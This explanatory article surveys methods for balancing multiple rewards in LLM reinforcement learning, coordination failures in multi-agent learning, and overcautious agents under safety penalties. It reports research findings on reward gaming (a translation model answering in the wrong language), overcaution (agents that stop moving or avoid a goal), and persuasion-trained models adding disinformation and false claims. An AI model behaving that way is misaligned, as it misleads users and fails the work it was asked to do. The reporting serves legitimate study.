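GRPO scores each attempt against others at the same task. This score, called the advantage, subtracts the average reward, so when rewards are added together, each one's influence depends on how much it varies between attempts. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26,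 or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The reward that varies less therefore has little influence on training.

Competition between the rewards makes this worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a rule for a single small training step of size η:

change in average reward i ≈ η × covariance of reward i with the total score

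Suppose the two rewards above have a correlation of −0.5, so their covariance is −2.5. The smaller reward's covariance with the sum is its own variance plus its covariance with the larger reward, or 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Because this is negative, training on the sum lowers the smaller reward.

MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, normalises each reward within its group before adding:

A = (R₁ − mean of R₁) / std of R₁ + (R₂ − mean of R₂) / std of R₂

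Both rewards now have a variance of 1, and each has a covariance of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with the total, so both should rise. With two rewards this works unless their correlation is exactly −1, in which case they cancel and the model learns nothing.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a simple choice among 50 actions. Three rewards measured much the same underlying quality, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, although they were more informative, while MO-GRPO learned all three.

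They then trained small language models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and ordinary GRPO increased it at the expense of accuracy. When translating into Japanese, Meta's Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English. In the Chinese version of the task, the share of its outputs that were not in Chinese was 14.7% before training, 68.7% after GRPO, and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

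A better reward would also have solved much of this problem. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language cut the figure to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. A judge model then preferred the translations to those of the untrained model 71.5% of the time for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Fixing each reward's scale in advance, using separate data, worked nearly as well as normalising within groups.

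Another test used two conflicting rewards. One came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right behaviour because both rewards matter, but it also means that the training achieved very little.

One reward can also dominate another because it is easier to earn, since a model can collect it long before it makes progress on the harder one. Shortening an answer is one of the easiest tasks. When Lu and Jiang trained models to be concise as well as good at the task, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. In another task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, presumably because such short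 summaries have few chances to be wrong, but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

### What GRPO loses when it normalises a sum

Suppose an LLM attempts a task twice, and each attempt is scored on two tests, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first attempt fails both tests. If the second passes one, the total rewards are 0 and 1, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean and standard deviation of 1. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean from its total and dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases. The second attempt therefore gets no more credit for passing both tests than for passing one.

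*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, drew attention to this loss. Its method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, as MO-GRPO does. It then normalises again over the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Before that second normalisation, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1 for passing one test and +2 for passing both.

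Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, showed that continuous rewards have a related problem. They trained models to caption images, with rewards for correctness, coverage and good writing. If GRPO adds the rewards before calculating advantages, any two captions in a group with the same total get the same advantage, however differently they earned it. This is not a fault if the developers value only the total, because the two captions are then equally good and should get equal credit.

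Normalising each reward separately does not break every tie, either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three attempts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. Separate normalisation gives non-zero advantages for each reward, but with equal weights they cancel exactly, because one reward is always 1 minus the other.

The experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with rewards for the correct call and for the required format. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its rate of correctly formatted output was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. The larger model gained less. Liu and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of not dividing by the standard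 deviation at all. This too separates the totals (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model scored 0% on format.

The second task was competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply. Under GDPO, correctness kept improving until training ended at 500 steps.

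Lowering the weight of the length reward might seem the obvious remedy. For a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit. Only at 0.25 was there a clear effect. What worked better was to change the reward itself and pay for brevity only if the answer was also correct. The results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, show the difference:

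| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

For both methods, changing the reward improved accuracy more than switching from GRPO to GDPO did with the original reward. The change also relaxed the length limit considerably, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. On easier mathematics tests, GRPO and GDPO were often within a percentage point of each other. On the third task, programming with three rewards, they had similar pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

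### Rewards that a model learns at different times

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation gives it a new weight in each group of attempts. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, 1 is correct and 15 are short enough. Both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.24, so each gets a weight of about 4.1, compared with 2 for a reward that half the attempts earn. Correctness and brevity get the same boost even though the model has almost mastered brevity and has barely begun to get answers right.

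*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stage-aware dynamic weighting. The method measures each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, over the whole training batch. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of all the coefficients. If a whole batch looked like the 16 attempts above, correctness would have a coefficient of 3.87 and brevity one of 0.26, so their weights would be 94% and 6%.

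The same weighting can help GRPO, where random variation in a reward the model has nearly mastered may hide early progress on another. The table below shows four attempts, modelled on an example by He and colleagues. The nearly mastered reward averages close to 1 and varies only by chance. On the new reward, attempt 1 scored 0.04 and the other three scored 0.

| Attempt | Mastered reward, relative to average | New reward, relative to average | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage with SAW weights |
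|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | +0.03 | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Plain GRPO reinforces attempt 2, which was merely lucky, and ignores the only attempt that made progress.

In the tool-calling task, the format reward began to rise quickly only after the correctness reward levelled off, around steps 25 to 30. SAW made the format reward rise sooner, but the final gains were small. On a newer version of the tool-calling benchmark, adding SAW raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO alone scored 35.6%, below GRPO's 36.3%, and GDPO with SAW scored 36.6%. Liu and colleagues had found GDPO ahead at that size on the older version, so the ranking of these methods is still uncertain.

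He and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards. Adding a constant to a reward changes its mean and therefore the weight SAW gives it, even though the constant has no bearing on which attempt is better. SAW's main advantage is that it added less than 3% to the time of a training step, whereas a method that sets weights by comparing the rewards' gradients added 159% to 189%.

### Conflicting gradients

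Gradient methods look directly at how each objective would change the model. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change of the model's weights improves that objective fastest. Take a model with only two weights and two objectives with the gradients

g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1)

Multiplying a step by an objective's gradient, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the step's approximate effect on that objective. The sum of the gradients is (0, 1). A step of (0, 1) improves objective 2 by 1 and does nothing for objective 1.

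*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a remedy called PCGrad. It first checks whether the gradients conflict, which they do if their product is negative. Here it is −1. PCGrad then removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

- g₁ becomes g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)
- g₂ becomes g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / |g₁|²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

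The projected gradients add up to (0.5, 1.5). A step in this direction improves objective 1 by 0.5 and objective 2 by 1. Compared with the plain sum, objective 1 gains and objective 2 loses nothing, but this is partly because the step is longer. If the step were the same length as the plain sum, the gains would be 0.32 and 0.63, so objective 2 would improve less than it does under the plain sum. If the original gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, projection would reduce both to zero, since no step could improve both objectives.

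Conflicts between rewards are easy to miss when training uses only their total. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) therefore trains a critic with a separate output for each part of a robot's reward, which exposes the conflicts and allows projection. For LLMs, *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) proposes a looser restriction that limits how much updates for users' preferences interfere with basic requirements such as accuracy.

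Projection has weak theoretical support. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad does not optimize a clear objective at each step and has a convergence guarantee only for two tasks. The paper's method, CAGrad, searches near the average gradient for the step that maximizes the smallest improvement across objectives.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted CAGrad to LLMs, training on pairs of responses labelled with the better one, without a separate reward. In 60% of the summarisation pairs, people judged the longer summary better, so quality and conciseness conflicted in those pairs. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary CAGrad corrected too far towards the objective that users cared less about. The adapted method therefore capped each objective's share of the correction at its weight.

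The experiments compared the new capped method with a plain weighted sum and another weighting method at five weight settings from 0.2 to 0.8. On summaries, the capped method gave the best range of trade-offs for both models tested. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only the capped method also improved conciseness. Results on helpfulness and harmlessness were more mixed. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, a judge model instructed to put harmlessness first chose the capped method's answers in 53% to 77% of comparisons. At equal weights, the capped method narrowly lost some comparisons.

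### Do these methods beat a well-tuned sum?

The projected step in the example, (0.5, 1.5), equals 2g₁ + 1.5g₂, which is a weighted sum with weights in the ratio 4 to 3. A developer who had chosen those weights at the start would have stepped in the same direction without any projection. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, the gradient methods choose new weights at every step, which may or may not be worth the extra computation.

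Several large comparisons suggest that complex methods for balancing objectives are often no better than simply adding the losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the losses matched or beat the complex methods in popular supervised and reinforcement learning tests, provided that training used standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. Its analysis suggests that many of the complex methods work partly as regularisation, which would explain why ordinary regularisation can replace them. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several other large studies with similar results, but adds that finding good weights usually takes many training runs.

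Most of this evidence comes from networks that learn several separate tasks. An LLM with several rewards differs because they all judge the same response, so a shorter answer changes every score at once. Lu and Jiang tested their new method, COVER, and nine existing ones, including the plain weighted sum and four gradient methods. They trained three small LLMs on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, since 18 of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model, this happened only with the plain weighted sum, and the problem went away when they switched the training algorithm to GRPO.

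Competition between the rewards caused most of the drop in accuracy. One Qwen2.5 model reached an accuracy of 0.535 when accuracy was its only reward and 0.359 with all three. The special methods did not reliably prevent this. With one of the gradient methods, accuracy on that model fell 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for the plain sum. Lu and Jiang's covariance rule does not fully explain the losses, because accuracy fell even though its covariance with the total reward was almost never negative. The rule covers only one small training step, and Lu and Jiang suspect that over many steps some models get stuck at solutions that favour the easy rewards.

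COVER raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. At the highest target tested, it raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight. A fixed weight of that size might have done as well, and some loss of conciseness would be expected with it. COVER did not stop the summaries from collapsing to a few tokens.

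The question is still open for LLMs. Most of the favourable results compare a new method with equal weights, which is a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because it covered a range of weights, but it used fixed data, whereas models in reinforcement learning train on their own attempts.

### Which trade-off do people want?

Better training can bring a model closer to the best available trade-offs, but it can't determine which one to choose. Normalising rewards is itself a choice, because it treats one standard deviation of readability as worth one standard deviation of accuracy, and a reader has no particular reason to agree. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this equal weighting can be wrong where priorities differ, for instance between safety and style.

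People often can't say in advance how much weight each reward should get. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. An economist could estimate the loss from house prices, but many people would find it unnatural to express their preference in terms of money. Choosing weights is even harder for a committee whose members want different things. The weights may also change even when everyone agrees on the principle. If a transport operator has to buy pollution credits on an open market, the right balance between pollution and delay changes with the price of the credits.

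They suggest computing a set of policies that covers the possible weights and letting people choose from it, since real alternatives are easier to compare than hypothetical ones. This takes more computation than training a single policy, possibly too much for a large model. But an operator who sees the three Pareto optimal settings of the mobile network may know at once that a delay of 30 ms is too long, even if they can't say how many milliseconds a kilowatt is worth. The operator has then in effect set a limit instead of a weight, which has its own difficulties.

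## Why do agents that learn together settle for a safe but poor outcome?

Suppose the operator decides how to trade off delay against power and gives both agents the same reward. Their goals no longer compete, and learning should converge because a team with one shared reward is playing a potential game. But it may converge to an outcome far worse than the best one the team could reach.

### The Climb Game

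Researchers often study this failure with the Climb Game. Two agents each choose A, B or C without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the same reward. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give these payoffs:

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
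| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both choose A. Early in training, however, each agent faces a partner that has learned nothing yet and chooses more or less at random. The average reward of each action is then:

| Action | Average for agent 1 | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The average payoff for A is (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3. When agents learn from averages, the large penalty for a mismatch makes A look like the worst choice to agent 1 and the second worst to agent 2, even though A can lead to the best result.

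1. Both agents move to C and earn 5.
2. Agent 1 still tries other actions now and then, and discovers that B earns 6 against C. It moves to B.
3. Agent 2 discovers that B earns 7 against B, and follows.

They have now reached a Nash equilibrium. If either agent tries A alone, the team gets −30 instead of 7. The agents could avoid that loss by switching to A at the same moment, but independent learners have no way to arrange this. They could also switch one at a time, using C as an intermediate step, but every such route includes an outcome worth 0, which is well below 7.

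This is called relative overgeneralisation. Agents that learn together drift towards an action that is tolerable with any partner and away from one that is best with the right partner. The problem is old, but *QSIM* (2026) still tests on the same payoffs, with the actions relabelled, and notes that many algorithms get stuck at the safer equilibria.

### How reliable must the partner be?

Choosing A pays only if the partner chooses it often enough. How often depends on what the partner does the rest of the time:

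| Partner's choice when it does not choose A | Agent 1 needs A from its partner | Agent 2 needs A from its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 31% of the time | 31% |
| B or C equally often | 61% | 65% |
| Always B | 73% | 77% |

The bottom row applies once the pair has settled on B. If A and B were the only actions, A would be the better choice for agent 1 once its partner played A at least 47% of the time. C raises this threshold because agent 1 can choose it and get 0 whether its partner plays A or B, so A has to average more than 0 to be the better choice.

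An agent is right to avoid A when its partner chooses A only a third of the time. But the partner learns from that avoidance, which gives it more reason to avoid A too. More training data of the same kind makes both agents more certain that A is a bad choice.

A single program that chose for both agents would compare the nine joint outcomes and pick the one worth 11. Garrido-Merchán points out that researchers can treat a team as one decision-maker when a central planner chooses for everyone, but not when the agents learn independently. The planner's calculation finds the best value, but it doesn't make each agent choose the action needed to reach it.

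The same reasoning gives a general rule for two agents with two choices each:

| Agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | a | b |
| Do not cooperate | c | d |

If a is greater than c and d is greater than b, both matching outcomes are equilibria. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, give the threshold. Cooperation pays if the partner cooperates with a probability above

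p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

When p* is above one half, game theorists call the uncooperative equilibrium risk-dominant. Independent learners whose choices contain some noise tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if both would earn more at the other equilibrium.

The threshold can be very high even when the payoffs look harmless. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two LLM agents each choose between making a query, which loses 0.10, and working locally, which earns 0.35. An agent gets another 0.15 if its partner queries, and a further 0.50 if both do. So a is 0.55, b is −0.10, c is 0.50 and d is 0.35. Both agents are better off if both query, but p* is 0.45/0.50, or 90%, so an agent whose partner queries 85% of the time does better by working locally.

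In games with many steps, this caution can look like a loss of interest in the task. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which two particles must reach a landmark at the same moment. Two agents steer each particle, one horizontally and one vertically. While all four explore at random, a particle tends to arrive alone, which lowers the reward. Under many training methods, the agents then learn to avoid the landmark, and they stay away long after they could have learned to arrive together. Penalties for accidents can also cause this collapse to caution in a single agent, but here the cause is the partners' random early moves.

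### Giving failures less weight

Most remedies make the agents optimistic, so that they learn more from good results than from bad ones. For example, an agent could judge each action by the highest reward it has ever received for it. In the Climb Game, both agents would then value A at 11 and every other action at 7 or less, so both would choose A.

That rule fails if rewards are random. Palmer and colleagues describe a version of the game in which (B, B) gives a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average reward is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the highest reward for each action will value B at 14 and prefer it to A.

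Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that raises an action's estimated value at one learning rate and lowers it at a smaller one. If the smaller rate is a tenth of the larger and the partner plays at random, the estimate for A settles around 6.7. Agent 1's estimate for its next best action is about 4.8 and agent 2's is about 5.4, so both now favour A. But the method can still overestimate an action whose rewards are random. In the version with random rewards, an agent whose partner always plays B will value B at about 12.7, which is more than the highest possible reward for A.

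In lenient learning, an agent becomes less optimistic over time. It ignores most bad results when an action is new and counts more of them as it gains experience. This suits the problem because early failures are mostly due to an untrained partner, while later ones are more likely to be due to the action itself.

Palmer and colleagues tested both methods in a longer version of the Climb Game, where two simulated firefighters move around a grid and each makes one irreversible choice that determines the outcome. Both methods mostly found good policies when the agents could watch each other choose, but settled on inferior ones when the agents had to choose in separate places. A third method, which discards episodes whose total reward falls outside the range of well-coordinated ones, consistently found the best policy in both layouts, even with random rewards. The comparison also suggests that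 letting agents see their partners' choices could help without changing the learning rule.

### Optimism in policy gradients

Current systems mostly use policy gradients, not Q-learning. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes these methods optimistic by setting every negative advantage to zero, a change that can take one line of code.

Suppose the agents have settled on B and the baseline is 7. An accidental match on A has an advantage of +4, while a mismatch involving A has an advantage of −37. Under ordinary training, it takes more than nine matches to outweigh one mismatch. Clipping sets the advantage of a mismatch to zero, so each match makes A more likely and mismatches don't offset the gain.

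Zhao and colleagues had agents play the Climb Game for 25 rounds. The optimistic agents scored 275, or 11 per round, while three strong conventional methods scored between 150 and 175, or 6 to 7 per round. In a related game, they varied the penalty for a mismatch. Without a penalty, every method scored the maximum of 250. With a penalty of 25 or more, the conventional methods all fell to 50 while the optimistic one stayed at 250. Two methods designed to make agents explore more did no better than the conventional ones. More exploration does not help agents that have already tried A and avoid it because they attribute the effects of their partners' choices to it.

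The optimistic method beat strong baselines on 13 of the 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The tasks also included the cooking game *Overcooked* and simulated robots in which different agents controlled different joints. The method learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks because it discards the information in every below-average attempt. Hysteretic learning with neural networks did poorly in *Overcooked*. Its most optimistic settings produced the highest value estimates and the worst play, because overestimates led to further overestimates. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by estimating advantages from the current policy's own attempts, but they acknowledge that their method could still fail when random rewards are misleading.

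*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism only for exploration. It trains extra networks whose estimates are meant only to rise, and uses them to decide which actions to try. The method achieved higher returns and win rates than several earlier ones, although training could be unstable early on.

Another approach derives optimism from an explicit attitude to risk. Instead of the average reward, the agent maximises

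(1/β) log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward. A positive β gives more weight to high rewards, and a negative β to low ones. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average. Take the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 2, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. At β = 0, the stag is worth the risk if the partner joins in more than 50% of the time. At β = 1 the threshold falls to 12%, and at β = −1 it rises to 88%.

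Mohammadi and colleagues proved that noisy learners who share the same attitude to risk reach the equilibrium with the highest payoff if they are risk-seeking enough, and the one with the best worst-case payoff if they are risk-averse enough. If the same equilibrium is best by both measures, their attitude to risk doesn't affect which equilibrium they reach.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds training methods on the same formula. In a small grid world, ordinary agents spent most of their time at a safe but inferior position, while risk-seeking agents moved to the best one, even though a partner's mistake next to it carried a 10-point penalty. The gain was much smaller in a task where two agents balance a ball on a table. The best risk-seeking setting averaged 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1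 for ordinary Q-learning, though its results varied less between runs than either. Most tasks probably penalize mismatched actions less severely than the Climb Game does, so optimism helps less in them.

Sheng and colleagues have the agents negotiate during training. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its proposed action in response to the others' proposals, until its expectations of its partners match what they will do. Under certain conditions, this provably avoids relative overgeneralisation. It also helps in cases where optimism alone does not. For example, if (A, B) and (B, A) are equally good but (A, A) and (B, B) are bad, two optimistic agents that each pick at random will fail half the time.

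### When the losses are real

A serious objection to optimism is that mismatches are just as harmful as before, even though they no longer affect what the agents learn. A reward of −30 in a simulator may correspond to an outage in a live mobile network, and an agent that ignores outages while it learns will cause more of them.

Even after successful training, agents may sometimes choose the wrong action. Suppose both agents in the Climb Game aim for A, but each picks B by mistake in a share e of rounds. If e is below 1/12, or about 8%, they still earn more than they would by aiming for C and making the same mistakes. Above that, they earn more by aiming for C, the safer action.

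*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz et al., 2026) tested this trade-off by training agents with varying risk aversion on a version of the Stag Hunt played on a nine-by-nine grid. The least risk-averse teams learned to hunt stag and earned a reward of about 60, while the most risk-averse settled for hares and earned about 20. When the researchers then made one partner ignore its trained policy some of the time, the more risk-averse agents kept most of their reward, while the less risk-averse agents lost a large share of theirs.

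Gonzales and colleagues measured the share of its original score that each team kept, so this does not show that cautious teams scored higher. A team that starts at 60 still has 20 after losing two-thirds of its score. Their results from *Overcooked* are better evidence for caution, because moderate risk aversion lowered scores only slightly there when both partners behaved normally. When the partner acted wrongly 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their score, and the others kept less than 40%.

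Optimism is therefore safest in a simulator, where mismatches do little harm and all the agents train together. Before deployment, an engineer can pair each agent with a partner that makes errors and check whether errors are rare enough for the ambitious policy to remain worthwhile. The case for caution is stronger when an agent's partners come from another supplier or may change without notice.

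### When agents exploit each other instead

Nearly all the optimistic methods above assume that the agents share one reward. If their rewards conflict, caution is not the only danger. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes two pressures against cooperation: exploiting a cooperative partner may pay more than cooperating with it, and mutual refusal may be better than being the one exploited. In the two-choice table, the first pressure is c − a, which one could call temptation. The second is d − b, the protection that an agent gets from refusing. Their signs determine what a self-interested agent will do in a single round:

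| Temptation (c − a) | Protection (d − b) | Self-interested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Cooperate with anyone |
| Negative | Positive | Cooperate only with a reliable enough partner |
| Positive | Negative | Exploit a partner that is likely enough to cooperate |
| Positive | Positive | Refuse to cooperate with anyone |

Caution is the case in the second row, and large losses from a mismatch make it worse by raising d − b. Aggression requires a positive temptation. If agents share a single reward and mutual cooperation is the team's best outcome, there is no such temptation, because no agent can gain by abandoning cooperation. Agents still have a motive to protect themselves against a mismatch, so teams can be timid even without any conflict of interest.

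A small change in payoffs can turn one problem into the other. In the query game of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, mutual querying is an equilibrium as long as the penalty for a query is below 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would still be better off if both queried, but each gains by leaving the querying to its partner. Optimism about the partner no longer helps, because a more cooperative partner is easier to exploit. Above 0.30, both agents do better working locally.

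The bottom row of the table describes the prisoner's dilemma when both agents also benefit from cooperating with each other. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on a repeated version of this game. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so in any single round an agent gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. To keep the model from reciting what it had read about the dilemma, the researchers left the game's name out of the prompt and called the moves "action1" and "action2".

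When rewarded for its own score, the model learned to defect, both against a fixed opponent that copied its last move and when two models trained against each other. Against the copying opponent, defection was a poor choice even for a selfish player, since constant defection earns 1 point per round after the first and constant cooperation would earn 3. The training scored each move by its immediate points, which may explain why later retaliation did not deter the model.

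Two other rewards produced mostly cooperative models. One was the sum of both players' scores, under which cooperating always adds 2 points. The other was a 3-point penalty for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated. Switching a selfish model to either reward halfway through training partly reversed what it had learned. The model trained on the sum also cooperated in almost every other game that Tennant and colleagues tried, including one where defection was better for both players. It had apparently learned to cooperate out of habit rather than to maximise the combined score.

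An agent that defects may be cautious or exploitative. Pairing it with a partner that always cooperates distinguishes the two, because a merely cautious agent will then cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes this test for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained in several social dilemmas. The models were trained with Advantage Alignment, which, like LOLA, takes account of how an agent's choices affect what its opponent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated with each other and with the constant cooperator but defected against a constant defector. In a negotiation game, they also avoided exploitation by agents trained with ordinary GRPO, each on its own reward. Training with GRPO on the sum of both agents' rewards produced cooperative agents.

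In a market, aggression may harm a third party. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to win over audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

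The models generally became more persuasive. Human participants preferred one trained model's sales pitches to those of its untrained version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, despite prompts to stay truthful. One pitch praised a watch case's silicone, although silicone wasn't in the product description. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The one exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

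Many of the absolute changes are small, and they did not always come with more wins. With the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet it won only 50.1% of comparisons with its untrained self. The competing messages also came from the same model, so there was no rival that learned and adapted. The experiment shows what a reward for winning can do to one model, but not whether two learning rivals would drive each other further. They might, because a false claim can win a sale and the buyer's loss does not reduce the seller's reward.

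## Why do safety penalties and limits produce agents that do too little?

Early accidents can make an agent too cautious even if it works alone. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise, while doing nothing gives 0. The action's average reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45, so the agent should always take it. But if one of its first five tries ends in an accident, the average so far is (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2, and doing nothing looks better.

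An agent that relies on this average stops taking the action, so it collects no more data that could correct the estimate. Seven more tries without an accident would have raised the average above zero. Overestimates, by contrast, tend to get corrected, because the agent keeps taking the action and collecting data on it.

A little bad luck can make an agent abandon a worthwhile action. If it gives up as soon as its average falls below zero, it has a 40% chance of doing so within ten tries. Raising the penalty for an accident to 15 still leaves the action worthwhile, at +0.20 on average, but the agent now has a 54% chance of giving up within 15 tries. The misleading early results come from chance here, rather than from untrained partners as in the Climb Game, and a heavier penalty makes each one harder to outweigh.

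### An agent that would not move

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in agents with neural networks. One agent had to cross a small island, laid out as a grid, to reach a goal. It earned a reward only at the goal, and entering the water ended the attempt with a large penalty. The researchers picked one of four maps at random for each attempt so that the agent could not memorise a single route. The agent explored at first, but soon it just stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the attempt timed out after 100 steps. Its value estimates were low for every cell, even those well away from the water.

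A second agent also received the distance from each cell to the nearest water. It learned low values for cells beside the water and higher values for cells farther inland, and it reached the goal. The task was therefore learnable despite the penalty. The first agent treated the whole island as dangerous because it could not tell where the danger was.

In another experiment, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to turn a pen to a target position. Dropping the pen incurred a penalty of 1, and training limited the average penalty per attempt, so a limit of 0.1 allowed roughly one drop in ten attempts. As the researchers tightened the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at turning it. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

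Mani and colleagues found that resetting the agent partway through training, to try to erase the effects of early accidents, caused many more failures and hardly improved performance. Other researchers had proposed resets for agents that rely too heavily on early experience.

The paper's method trains a second network on the agent's recent experience to predict how many steps separate each state from an accident, and gives the agent this prediction as part of its input. On the pen task, this raised the average score of a standard method from 4,154 to 7,176 and cut the number of drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. In a driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, while the total penalty for collisions fell by about a quarter. The results varied widely between the five training runs, so these averages are rough. The method also wrongly rates the start of a long one-way road to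 a hazard as safe, because the hazard is many steps away.

### From a weight to a limit

The hand experiment used constrained reinforcement learning, which replaces a fixed penalty for accidents with a limit on them. The agent has a reward and a separate cost, and training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J is the expected total reward, C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common way to formalise safety in reinforcement learning.

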